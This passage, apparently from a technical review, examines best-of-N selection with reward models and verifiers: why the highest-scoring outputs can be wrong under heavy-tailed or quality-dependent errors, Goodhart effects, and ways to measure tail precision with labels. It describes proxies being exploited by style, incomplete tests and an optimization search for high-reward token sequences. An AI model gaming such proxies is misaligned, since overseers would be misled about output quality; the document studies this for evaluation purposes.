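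Even when accuracy rises to 100%, it can do so slowly. With a perfect verifier, the chance of failure is (1 − π)^N, which shrinks exponentially with N. Yano and colleagues show that if the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves, and the correct answers' scores reach higher, the chance of failure shrinks only roughly as a power of N.

Dorner and colleagues prove that a verifier's accuracy at large N cannot be predicted from its accuracy at small N alone. For any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of samples n, there are two other verifiers whose accuracies match it as closely as one likes up to n. As N grows further, the accuracy of one goes to 0% and that of the other to 100%.

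The proof changes only a tiny fraction of scores at the very top, and B can illustrate it. Suppose the highest-scoring 0.01% of outputs were all wrong. At N = 64, the winner comes from this group 0.6% of the time, so accuracy at every N up to 64 would change by less than half a percentage point. At N = 100,000, nearly every winner comes from it, and accuracy would be close to zero. If the same outputs were all correct, accuracy would instead approach 100%. Tests up to N = 64 could hardly distinguish either version from the unchanged B, whose accuracy approaches 40%.

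An evaluator who knows that the ROC curve is concave knows that more samples will do no harm, but not whether they will help.

Dorner and colleagues looked for this divergence on real questions. For one GSM8K question, they had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, write 1,000 answers. Several other models served as verifiers, scoring each answer from 0 to 10 after reasoning about it, and the researchers averaged five such scores per answer. They then estimated each verifier's ROC curve and simulated best-of-N by resampling the answers. The verifiers' accuracies were almost identical up to about N = 3 and then spread apart. Their ROC curves were alike at lenient thresholds but had different slopes near the origin, as the theory requires. The formula's predictions closely matched the simulated accuracies.

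The same 1,000 answers supplied both the curves and the simulations, so the close match confirms the formula but doesn't show that it can forecast results. The team also chose this question, from among the first ones the small model got wrong, because it illustrated the point particularly well. Their results on the whole GSM8K test set are better evidence that the problem extends beyond this question. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers, accuracy was the same when the system drew few samples, but a noticeable gap opened as it drew more.

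An impossibility proof covers the worst case, so real verifiers might still be predictable, but Iyengar's results are not encouraging. He estimated score distributions from a small labelled pilot and used them to forecast accuracy at larger N. For systems that return the highest-scoring answer, the forecasts were no better than extending a fitted power law. The method was more useful for deciding how to spend a fixed budget, since an error that affects every option equally doesn't change which one is best. Its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight.

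Gui and colleagues advise never extending a rising curve beyond the number of labelled answers per prompt. In one of their simulations, accuracy was still rising at N = 512, although their theory shows that it must eventually fall back to the base rate.

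## What kinds of scoring error make the highest-scoring outputs wrong?

An output can score very high because it is very good or because the proxy has badly overrated it. The likelier explanation depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

The simplest model treats a score as true quality plus a random error that has nothing to do with the quality. Suppose a correct output has a quality of 1 and an incorrect one a quality of 0. An output that scores 10 is then either correct with an error of 9 or incorrect with an error of 10. If p(x) is the probability density of an error of size x, the odds that an output with score s is correct are

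π/(1 − π) × p(s − 1)/p(s)

The first factor is the base-rate odds. The second compares the two explanations, and its behaviour at large s determines whether extreme scores can be trusted.

### Gaussian, Laplace and heavy-tailed errors

Gaussian errors follow a bell curve, on which each extra point of error cuts the likelihood by a larger proportion than the last. If their standard deviation is σ, the second factor is e^((2s − 1)/(2σ²)), which grows without limit as s rises, so a very high score almost guarantees a correct output.

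Laplace errors become rarer by the same proportion with every extra point, so the second factor stays at e^(1/b), where b measures the spread of the errors. Precision therefore levels off.

With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from Student's t distribution, the probability falls ever more slowly as the error grows. An error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99, so the second factor approaches one and the odds that an output is correct return to the base rate.

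The table shows the share of correct outputs at each score, for a base rate of 20%. The three distributions have different spreads, so the trend down each column matters more than the comparison across a row.

| Score | Gaussian (σ = 1) | Laplace (b = 1) | Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 75% | 40% | 42% |
| 5 | 96% | 40% | 35% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40% | 27% |
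| 20 | over 99.9% | 40% | 23% |

Gui and colleagues prove the general version for any quality R that has a lower and an upper limit. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls, far out in the tail. As the score rises, the expected quality of an output with that score approaches

m(λ) = E[R·e^(λR)] / E[e^(λR)]

This is an average over the model's outputs that gives better outputs more weight. For Gaussian errors, λ is infinite and the average becomes the best quality available. For Laplace errors, λ is 1/b, which gives a plateau between the mean and the best. For heavy-tailed errors, λ is zero and the result is the unweighted mean. Best-of-N approaches the same limits as N grows.

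Best-of-N with heavy-tailed errors must therefore have a finite best N if it beats a random pick at any N. Gui and colleagues calculate that, with a base rate of 50% and errors from Student's t distribution, accuracy peaks at N = 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and 22 to 24 for five. With more degrees of freedom, the tails are thinner and the peak comes at a higher N. For 30 degrees of freedom, it is beyond N = 512.

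A more accurate proxy delays the decline but does not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak only from N = 12 to N = 32, though it also made the later fall smaller. The decline can occur even if only a tiny fraction of outputs have heavy-tailed errors and the rest have Gaussian ones, because that fraction eventually produces nearly all the extreme scores.

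*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is the earlier source for the danger of heavy tails. It considers the average true quality of all outputs scoring at least t, which is the counterpart of tail precision when quality is a matter of degree, and it puts no upper limit on quality. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, this average falls back to the overall mean as t rises. Strict selection then does no better than no selection, which is all that "catastrophic" means here. If the errors thin out faster than exponentially, the average grows without limit.

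*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that led to the paper, explains the contrast by the most likely way to reach a high total. On a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the values beyond four standard deviations are also beyond five. Extreme quality and extreme error are therefore both very rare, and a high total usually combines a moderate amount of each. With heavy tails, one very large value is more likely than two fairly large ones, so a high total consists almost entirely of quality or almost entirely of error. Whichever has the heavier tail then produces nearly all the top scores.

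### When errors are larger for bad outputs

The assumption that scoring error is independent of what is being judged is convenient but not very plausible. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives the example of an expert who judges ordinary research proposals well but could be fooled by one written to manipulate the reader.

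Even Gaussian errors can make the highest-scoring outputs wrong if their variance depends on quality. Far above the mean, the density of scores s at a given quality level falls roughly as e^(−s²/(2σ²)), where σ is the standard deviation of the error. The mean affects only lower-order terms in the exponent. At high enough scores, outputs from the quality level with the largest σ therefore outnumber all others, however low their mean score. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N then converges to that quality level as N grows. If that level is below average, best-of-N does worse than picking at random.

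One simulation used output qualities spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, with larger scoring errors for worse outputs. When score and quality had a correlation of 0.5, the average quality of the highest-scoring of N outputs peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 1.94 at N = 512. Since no output's quality exceeded 1.73, the average at N = 512 was below the zero expected from picking at random. At a correlation of 0.8, the proxy ordered 83% of pairs correctly, but average quality still fell after N = 32. At 0.9 and 0.95, no decline appeared by N = 512.

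Even an improvement to a proxy can cause the problem. Another comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* starts with true values that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, plus independent Gaussian errors with variance 4. Stricter thresholds then select ever better outputs. Now suppose the proxy becomes perfect for all outputs with a value above 1 or below −1. Nearly every extreme score then comes from the mediocre outputs in between, because only they can have large errors, and the average value of the selected outputs never gets far. (The comment puts the limit at 0. It is actually 1, because the better outputs within that range need smaller errors to reach the threshold.)

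### The contest between correct and incorrect outputs

For right-or-wrong tasks, Yano and colleagues drop the idea of an error altogether and compare two score distributions, one for correct outputs and one for incorrect outputs. Call their means μc and μw and their standard deviations σc and σw. If both are Gaussian, accuracy rises with N at first and later falls when

μc > μw and σw > σc

The higher mean of the correct outputs wins most comparisons between typical scores. But the highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), so as n grows, the highest incorrect score climbs faster than the highest correct one. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of samples at which they draw level:

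n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct outputs, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. Suppose also that 20% of outputs are correct. A correct output then outscores an incorrect one 91% of the time, but the share of outputs that are correct falls from 69% at a score of 4 to 33% at 6 and below 1% at 8.

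The formula gives n* = e^4.5, or about 90. Numerical integration shows that best-of-N accuracy peaks at 63% around N = 18, falls to 53% at N = 90 and 23% at N = 1,000, and approaches zero as N grows further. So n* is an approximate scale, and a user who took it for the best N would draw about five times as many samples as the optimum. It marks the point where correct and incorrect outputs are about equally likely to have the top score, which comes after the peak, and it leaves out the four-to-one ratio of incorrect to correct outputs.

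Yano and colleagues tested whether real scores have this pattern, using an existing collection of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model that answered it. The problems came from benchmarks in maths, formal proof and programming, and six reward models scored the responses. For each reward model, the team averaged the means and variances of correct and incorrect outputs' scores on three combinations of benchmark and generating model. Correct outputs had the higher mean in all 18 cases, and incorrect outputs had the larger variance in 16. At the level of individual problems, 71% of instances met both conditions for a rise followed by a fall.

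Accuracy fell much less often than that within the range they tested. Overall accuracy was still rising at N = 8,192 for all four reward models for which they tabulate it. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, it rose from 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192. But on the problems where extra samples did harm, accuracy with the same reward model fell from 16% to 5%.

One likely reason for the gap is that many crossovers lie far beyond 8,192 samples. When this reward model scored answers to MATH problems by Pythia-12B, an early open model, the scores had variances of 19 for correct answers and 20 for incorrect ones, and the means differed by more than four points. Putting those averages into the formula gives an extremely large n*.

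The Gaussian assumption is also only approximate. For a smaller Skywork model, 45% of the sets of correct scores passed a goodness-of-fit test for a Gaussian, compared with only 23% of the sets of incorrect scores. On GSM8K, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer tail on the low side with all six reward models, so some of their extra variance came from very low scores, which are never selected. Larger score variance among incorrect outputs is a reason to label some of the top-scoring outputs, but it is not enough to predict a decline.

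### Why the shape of the scores is not enough

All of these results depend on knowing which outputs are correct. Without labels, an evaluator sees only the combined score distribution of correct and incorrect outputs, which doesn't show whether the highest-scoring ones are correct. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs score far above the rest. They could be the only correct solutions to a hard problem, or they could be wrong answers that all exploit the same flaw in the proxy. The histogram would look identical in both cases, but precision in the top 1% would be 100% in the first and zero in the second.

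Precision at a score s depends on the ratio pc(s)/pw(s), where pc and pw are the score densities of correct and incorrect outputs. The histogram shows only their weighted sum, πpc(s) + (1 − π)pw(s), where π is the fraction of outputs that are correct. A heavy tail in the sum may be a good sign if it comes from correct outputs.

This limits what we can conclude from the test of real reward models by Kwa and colleagues. They had a Llama chat model write 16,000 short responses and scored them with Starling 7B, an open reward model. The scores looked approximately Gaussian, though scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were more ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues take light-tailed scores as a strong sign that the errors are light-tailed too, which is reasonable if errors are independent of quality. But a nearly Gaussian distribution can also come from mixing correct outputs whose scores vary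 little with incorrect outputs whose scores vary more.

Gui and colleagues checked whether the spread of the top scores could predict where a limit on N would help. The spread did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.36 and a wide margin of error. Tail excess, which requires labels, had an AUC of 0.98.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, nevertheless use the shape of the scores to decide how aggressively to select. Their "heavy tail" is not the heavy-tailed error described above. They rescale scores to run from 0 to 1 and call the tail heavy if many candidates are close to the maximum. To measure this for each prompt, they take the K highest scores, with K about the square root of N, and calculate

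κ = average of ln(gap of the next score below / gap of each top score)

where a gap is the distance from the maximum. If the top three scores are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95 and the next is 0.90, the gap of 0.10 is ten, five and two times the others, and κ is about 1.5. A large κ means a heavy tail.

The system then picks an answer at random, with weights that favour high scores. If the tail is light, the weights grow exponentially with the score, which comes close to ordinary best-of-N. If the tail is heavy, the weights grow only linearly.

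A theoretical bound limits the worst-case loss from selection to the proxy's average error over the model's ordinary outputs, multiplied by a factor that grows as selection concentrates on fewer outputs. If many candidates score near the maximum, favouring the very highest adds little to the expected score but still increases the risk. The gain is larger when high scores are rare. The distribution of scores therefore helps to show how much harm errors could do and how much there is to gain, but not whether the top-scoring outputs are wrong.

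In tests on maths, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 samples, best-of-N typically improved and then got worse as N grew. A purely linear rule levelled off early. Hsu and colleagues report that their adaptive method peaked higher than the linear rule and avoided the later decline seen with best-of-N.

They also warn that κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and can mislead when scores form several clusters. The clustering problem could matter a good deal, because a proxy that separates right from wrong answers may well produce two clusters. The method is best treated as a precaution for when no labels are available.

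### Where extreme false scores come from

**Incomplete tests** can give a wrong program the same top score as a correct one. In Iyengar's comparison, 31% of GPT-4o's incorrect programs passed HumanEval's original tests. Generating more samples cannot expose a fault the tests don't check for, because every program with that fault also passes.

**Style and format** can raise an answer's score without making it correct. Gui and colleagues looked at six reward models whose highest-scoring answers to MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, were correct less often than average. Incorrect programs in the top eighth of scores were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs. They were also more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and come with an explanation outside the code, but less likely to include examples or checks of the program's behaviour. These are correlations, so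 they do not prove that these differences caused the high scores. As a control, the team also tested a deliberately shallow scorer based on verbosity, and its top-scoring answers were worse than average on all five tasks.

**Inputs unlike the training data** are a third source of error. Reward models learn from conversations in which a user asks a question and an assistant answers. Gui and colleagues gave a Tulu reward model answers to maths problems without the questions, formatted as user messages. With normal inputs, answers in the top 1% of scores were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. With the altered inputs, they were correct 3.1 points less often than average. Best-of-N accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was six points lower at N = 256.

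The missing question alone does not explain the result, because the top 1% was again 4.9 points better than average when the team restored the usual conversation format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted. The unfamiliar format probably contributed, although the experiment did not isolate its effect. A Skywork reward model did not have this problem with the same answer-only inputs, so the weakness was specific to the proxy.

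A flaw in a proxy harms best-of-N only if the model writes outputs that trigger it. As Wahi points out, the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the original model produces it and on the number of draws. Kwa and colleagues, for example, used an optimization method to search directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the Llama model's own responses. But the probability of the Llama model writing it was less than 1 in 10^500, so no realistic number of samples would include it.

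## How is tail precision measured, and how many labels does it take?

To measure tail precision, an evaluator samples high-scoring outputs and checks them with a method more reliable than the proxy. This can require many outputs and labels, because very high scores are rare and, if the proxy is good, errors among them are rarer still.

### Building and labelling a pool

A measurement could go as follows:

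1. Collect prompts like the ones the system will face. Generate many outputs for each, with the same model and settings as the system to be deployed.
2. Score every output with the proxy and rank the outputs to each prompt.
3. Divide the rankings into bands, such as the top 0.1%, the next 0.9% and the next 9%, and pick outputs at random from each band.
4. Label those outputs as correct or incorrect with a stronger check. Hide the proxy's scores from whoever does the labelling.
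5. For each threshold, estimate the share of outputs above it that are correct. Plot this share against the threshold, with a confidence interval at each point.
6. Use some of the prompts to choose a threshold and the rest to measure its precision.

The check in step 4 should be independent of the proxy, since a check with the same blind spots would approve the same wrong outputs. For code it could be a much larger set of tests, and for a proof it could be a mathematician. Expert checking is slow. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that labelling each step of 200 AI-written solutions to olympiad-level maths problems took over 500 hours of human work. AI checkers are faster, but the weaker ones tested in the paper marked nearly every step as correct.

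If a system accepts or rejects single answers at a fixed score threshold, the evaluator should use raw scores instead of ranks within each prompt.

Gui and colleagues found tied scores in 73% of prompts for the median pairing of reward model and task. A threshold cannot separate tied outputs, so if a judge gives full marks to 8% of answers, the strictest possible band is the top 8%. When ranking outputs, Gui and colleagues give each tied output the average correctness of its tied group, which matches the expected result of breaking ties at random.

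### Tail excess and the best-of-N curve

Gui and colleagues calculate tail excess from a labelled pool of 32 answers per prompt. They take the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring, subtract the share among all 32, and average the difference over prompts. If three of the top four and 12 of the 32 are correct, the excess for that prompt is 75% − 37.5%, or 37.5 percentage points. A negative average means the top-scoring answers are correct less often than a random pick from the pool. Best-of-N draws mostly on the top 1/N or so of scores, so the top eighth is most informative about N near 8.

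The same pool also gives the accuracy of best-of-N for every N up to the pool size K, with no further sampling. Number the answers to a prompt from 1 for the lowest score to K for the highest, and let c_j be 1 if answer j is correct and 0 if not. Then

accuracy at N = Σ c_j · C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), summed from j = N to K

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that answer j has the highest score among N answers drawn at random from the pool.

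If only the second-highest-scoring answer in a pool of four is correct, a random answer is correct 25% of the time. The correct answer scores highest in two of the six possible pairs, so accuracy at N = 2 is 33%. It scores highest in one of the four possible triples (25%) and never when all four answers are included (0%). Averaging the accuracy at each N over many prompts gives the full curve.

The formula also shows which labels matter. With 256 answers per prompt, the top-scoring answer gets 25% of the weight in best-of-64 accuracy, and the top 16 together get 99%. Labeling only those 16 is enough to compute the pool's best-of-64 accuracy to within one percentage point. At N = 256, the top answer for each prompt gets all the weight, so the curve is least certain there.

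### Choosing a threshold on separate data

An evaluator who tries many thresholds and reports the best result will tend to overstate precision. Suppose 20 thresholds all have a true precision of 90%, and each is tested on a separate set of 50 labelled outputs. About half the time, at least one of them will score 98% or better by luck. In practice, thresholds share many of their outputs, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

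The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of prompts and measure its precision on another. Splitting by prompt matters because answers to the same prompt often share mistakes. Gui and colleagues do this twice, swapping the halves, so that every prompt is used once for testing.

An evaluator who wants a guarantee can fix a list of candidate thresholds in advance and test them all on fresh data. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this with 20 candidates. If the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of approving a bad threshold, each candidate gets a twentieth of that risk, so it must pass at 99.75% confidence. The evaluator can then pick the most lenient threshold that passes.

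*I-CALM* (2026) tests thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to lenient, and stops at the first failure. With a single starting point, each test can use the full 5% risk. But if precision drops among the highest scores, or if too few outputs reach the strictest threshold, the procedure fails its first test and approves no threshold. *I-CALM* therefore allows several starting points and divides the risk among them.

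### How many labels are enough?

Suppose an evaluator labels n outputs above the threshold and all of them are correct. If true precision were only 99%, the chance of this would be 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A clean run of 299 labels therefore supports a precision of at least 99% with 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets the same number for safety tests that look for harmful outputs. Any errors raise the requirement:

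| Precision to support (95% confidence) | Labels with no errors | With one error | With two errors | Samples to find the error-free labels in the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 59,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 299,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 2,995,000 |

These label counts are minimums that assume no errors, and even a good proxy can easily make one. A proxy with a true precision of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 labeled outputs. Testing 20 thresholds at 99.75% confidence each would raise the number of labels needed to show 99% precision, with no errors found, from 299 to 597.

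The last column follows from the definition of the band, since only one output in 1,000 falls in the top 0.1%. At the prices Plesner and colleagues reported for grading medical answers, scoring 299,000 outputs with a small Gemma model would cost about $135, and labelling 299 of them with Claude Opus 4.6 about $40. Generating the outputs would cost extra. If the task needed human experts working at the pace of those in Hard2Verify, the 299 labels would take about 750 hours.

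### Why answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence

These numbers assume independent labels. An evaluator can come close to that by generating 1,000 answers to each of 299 prompts and labeling only the top-scoring answer to each. Strictly, this measures best-of-1,000, since 37% of such pools contain no answer above the true 99.9th percentile. Generating 10,000 answers to each of 30 prompts and labeling ten per prompt from the top 0.1% takes about the same number of samples but gives much weaker evidence. If the proxy has a flaw that affects one prompt, all ten labeled answers to that prompt may be wrong, and 30 prompts give few chances to find such a flaw.

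Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of labels per prompt and ρ is the correlation between labels for the same prompt. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 300 labels are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. If all 300 are correct, they support a precision of roughly 95%, instead of the 99% that 300 independent labels would support. When ρ = 1, each prompt counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out, and the 300 labels support only about 90%. An evaluator who has seen no errors cannot estimate ρ from the labels, so the cautious choice is to count prompts instead of labels.

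*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up test of Theoria, the system that either certifies an answer or declines to give one. With open-weight models, 92 of 105 certified answers (87.6%) matched the answer key. Because of repeated runs, the answers came from only 47 problems. Treating them as independent would give a 95% interval of about 80% to 93%. Gupta and colleagues resampled whole problems instead and got a wider interval, 78% to 96%.

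### Labelling more of the highest scores

Labelling outputs at random wastes effort when an evaluator mainly cares about the very highest scores. The evaluator can label a larger share of the high-scoring outputs, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

Suppose 5,000 outputs pass a threshold, with 500 in the top score band and 4,500 below it. The evaluator labels 250 outputs from each group and finds 200 correct in the top band (80%) and 240 correct in the lower one (96%). The raw share correct is 440 out of 500, or 88%, but this gives the top band too much influence, because each top-band label represents two outputs and each lower-band label represents 18. The weighted estimate is (200 × 2 + 240 × 18) / 5,000, or 94.4%. Estimated precision is therefore about 94% for all outputs above the threshold but only 80% in the top band, where a search would select outputs.

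The general rule is to weight each label by P/Q, where P is the output's ordinary probability of selection and Q is its probability under the altered scheme. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* to estimate very low failure rates on grade-school maths problems. They generate problems from templates and learn which names and numbers tend to cause failures. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model, involved the fraction 2/7. Sampling failure-prone problems more often, and correcting with the weights, reduced the number of model runs needed for a given precision by a factor of up to 156.

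The method fails if an output that could be wrong has no chance of selection, because no weight can make up for a missing label. Very large weights are also a problem, since one unlucky label can then dominate the estimate. Kim and colleagues therefore draw some samples from the original distribution. If a tenth of the draws come from it, no weight can exceed ten.

Kim and colleagues choose which prompts to run, whereas the example above involves choosing which existing outputs to label. Choosing outputs reduces the number of labels needed but not the amount of generation, because the model still has to write about 1,000 answers for each one in the top 0.1%.

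### When the reference check is wrong

Suppose 1,000 outputs pass the threshold and 900 are correct. A reference check that accepts every correct output and 20% of the wrong ones would accept 920, so measured precision would be 92% instead of the true 90%. If the check also rejected 5% of the correct outputs, it would accept 855 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, and measured precision would fall to 87.5%.

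If the evaluator knows the check's own true and false positive rates, T_r and F_r, a standard correction recovers the true figure:

corrected precision = (measured precision − F_r) / (T_r − F_r)

In the example, this gives (0.875 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 90%. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges. The two rates must be estimated from a smaller sample that humans have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 30% of incorrect ones and 30% of answers overall. Even with unlimited judged answers, it takes about 200 human labels to get a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points.

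To measure tail precision, the human-labelled sample should come from the tail. Wrong outputs there have already scored highly on one automatic measure, and a second automatic check may well accept them too. Suppose a check accepts all correct outputs, 20% of ordinary wrong outputs and 60% of high-scoring wrong ones. If the true precision is 90%, the check will accept 96% of the tail. Correcting that figure with the 20% rate gives an estimate of 95%, which is still five percentage points too high.

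Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when a correction based on one model's answers was applied to another's. On biology questions, one judge's T_r − F_r was 0.38 for answers from a Qwen model but only 0.09 for answers from a Gemma model. Because the correction divides by this difference, a value near 0.1 turns an error of one percentage point into an error of about ten. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models reversed their apparent ranking, with high apparent confidence.

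Fiedler found that a different correction, PPI++, is more stable with poor judges. It starts from the share of outputs that humans labelled correct and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the large sample and on the human-labelled one. Suppose humans find 90% of a sample correct, while the judge passes 94% of that sample and 92% of the large one. The human-labelled sample was probably slightly better than average, so PPI++ lowers the estimate. With a fraction of one half, the estimate falls by one percentage point, to 89%.

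Calibrating the check is difficult at very high precision because there are so few wrong outputs to calibrate it on. If 99% of tail outputs are correct, 1,000 human labels will turn up only about ten errors. It is simpler to assume a pessimistic detection rate and collect more labels. If the check never rejects a correct output and catches 80% of wrong ones, supporting 99% precision takes 373 clean results instead of 299. If the check catches half of the wrong ones, 598 are needed. With no information about the detection rate, no number of clean results is enough. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that a judge's report of no failures puts no limit on the true failure rate until independent human labels show how many failures the judge catches.

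Asking the same judge to rate an item again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on the VerifyBench benchmark, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

### How grading rules change the figure

The answer key may also be wrong or incomplete. In the original test, 96 of Theoria's 105 certified answers matched the key, and Saldivar and Slivinski give a 95% interval of 84.5% to 95.4% for this strict precision. They also report a lenient precision, where a mismatched answer counts as correct if AI graders find a defensible dispute with the key, such as a different convention or reading of the question. All nine mismatches qualified, so the lenient result is 105 out of 105, with an interval of 96.5% to 100%.

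A panel of four AI judges then examined the nine disputed answers. It consistently favoured Theoria on two and the answer key on one, and the other six remained ambiguous. Counting the ambiguous answers as wrong gives 98 correct out of 105, or 93%. Counting them as correct gives 104, or 99%. The precision for the same 105 answers can therefore be 91%, 93%, 99% or 100%, depending on how the disputed answers are counted.

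The review could only raise the lenient figure, because it rechecked answers that didn't match the key but not answers that might have matched a mistaken key. The lenient figure also isn't comparable with the strict figures of 92% and 93% for the two general-purpose judges, whose errors weren't reviewed in the same way. A fair comparison would fix the grading rule in advance and apply it to every system. Even 105 correct answers out of 105 would fall well short of the 299 labels needed to support a claim of 99% precision.

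A stricter definition of "correct" changes the figure much more. Gupta and colleagues asked outside AI auditors who did not have the answer key whether the certified proofs were valid. The auditors accepted between 61% and 68% of the proofs, depending on how the researchers combined the verdicts, while 87.6% of the answers matched the key. No human or proof checker has determined which rejections were right, and the auditors saw abridged proofs, so some rejections may be due to missing context. A developer can use the 87.6% figure only if they need just the final answer and will not rely on the reasoning.

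### What a finite pool or unlabelled scores cannot show

Best-of-N accuracy for N above K can't be reliably predicted from a pool of K answers per prompt. Gui and colleagues prove that for any accuracy curve, another curve can match it arbitrarily closely up to K and then return to its base rate. If a proxy's errors are confined to the top 0.01% of scores, a pool of 256 has a 2.5% chance of containing an answer from that group, so these errors can change accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points at any N up to 256. At N = 30,000, 95% of the winners would come from that group. Adding prompts makes the measured curve more precise but does not extend it beyond K, so the pool for each prompt should be at least as large as the largest N the system will use.

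Measuring precision requires labels, because correct and incorrect outputs can have the same distribution of scores. Scores without labels can still show how often outputs pass, how many samples rejection sampling will need and whether ties limit the choice of threshold. A change in the scores can also be a sign that an earlier measurement is out of date, for example if the pass rate jumps after a change to the model, as can happen during training.

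High acceptance rates can make agreement between AI judges a misleading substitute for labels. In the follow-up test of Theoria, pairs of open-weight auditors accepted roughly 89% to 94% of the certified proofs, but they agreed on individual proofs about as often as expected by chance.

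## How often are top-scoring outputs correct in tests, and does average accuracy reveal it?

Measured precision ranges from at least 99%, for programs that compare maths answers with a reference solution, to 6.5%, for an AI system that checked its own solutions to open research problems. The spread comes partly from the base rate of correct outputs and partly from what the graders counted as correct, which ranged from a matching final answer to a valid solution of the problem as its author intended it.

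### Programs that pass the tests

Researchers can measure the precision of a set of unit tests by running a much larger set on the programs that pass it. Stroebl and colleagues did this with HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. The extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many hidden tests. GPT-4o and models from the Llama and Command families wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. The researchers counted a program as a false pass if it passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

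Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that were correct rose roughly linearly with the model's single-attempt accuracy, across model families. For many of the weaker models, this share was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. The accuracy of rejection sampling can't exceed the precision of its verifier, so these models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o by writing more programs and filtering them with the original tests.

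Stroebl and colleagues report false passes as a share of passing programs (one minus precision), while Iyengar reports them as a share of incorrect programs (F), so their results can differ without conflicting. In Iyengar's comparison, the original HumanEval tests passed only 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's incorrect programs but 31% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's passing programs can still be correct more often, because far fewer of its programs are incorrect. Suppose Vicuna gets 10% of its programs right, GPT-4o gets 87% right, and every correct program passes. Of 1,000 programs by Vicuna, 100 correct and about 14 incorrect ones pass, a precision of 88%. Of 1,000 by GPT-4o, 870 correct and about 40 incorrect ones pass, a precision of 96%.

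A subset of tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect. If a model needs many attempts before any program passes, the task is probably hard for it, and the program that passes is more likely to be wrong. For every model, the false passes also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less well than the correct programs did.

The extended tests can also miss bugs, so true precision may be lower than measured. People wrote the original tests, and Stroebl and colleagues leave open whether AI-written tests would behave the same way. The tasks are short, self-contained functions, much simpler than the real software projects in METR's study.

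### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Maths benchmarks usually count a solution as correct if its final answer matches the key. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also had people read the solutions step by step. The annotators looked for right answers that depended on skipped steps, invalid logic, miscalculation or a misunderstood concept, and ignored slips that made no difference.

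In one case, a model asked for the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 calculated the sum as 3.32 instead of 3.85, but still rounded down to the correct answer, 3. In another, Llama-3.1-70B described seven steps for solving a competition problem and gave the right answer, 245, without doing any of the calculations.

The test used 100 problems from the MATH benchmark, 90 from AIME, a harder US competition, and 100 at olympiad level. Llama and Qwen-Math models wrote up to 256 solutions per problem, and the team selected among them with best-of-N, reward-weighted voting and two kinds of tree search. Accuracy generally rose with N, both when only the final answer had to be right and when the reasoning also had to be sound, but the gap between the two persisted.

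Among solutions that reached the right answer, the share that were flawed was larger on harder problems. It was also larger for general-purpose models than for specialised ones. Even the small, specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lower share than Llama-3.1-70B, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

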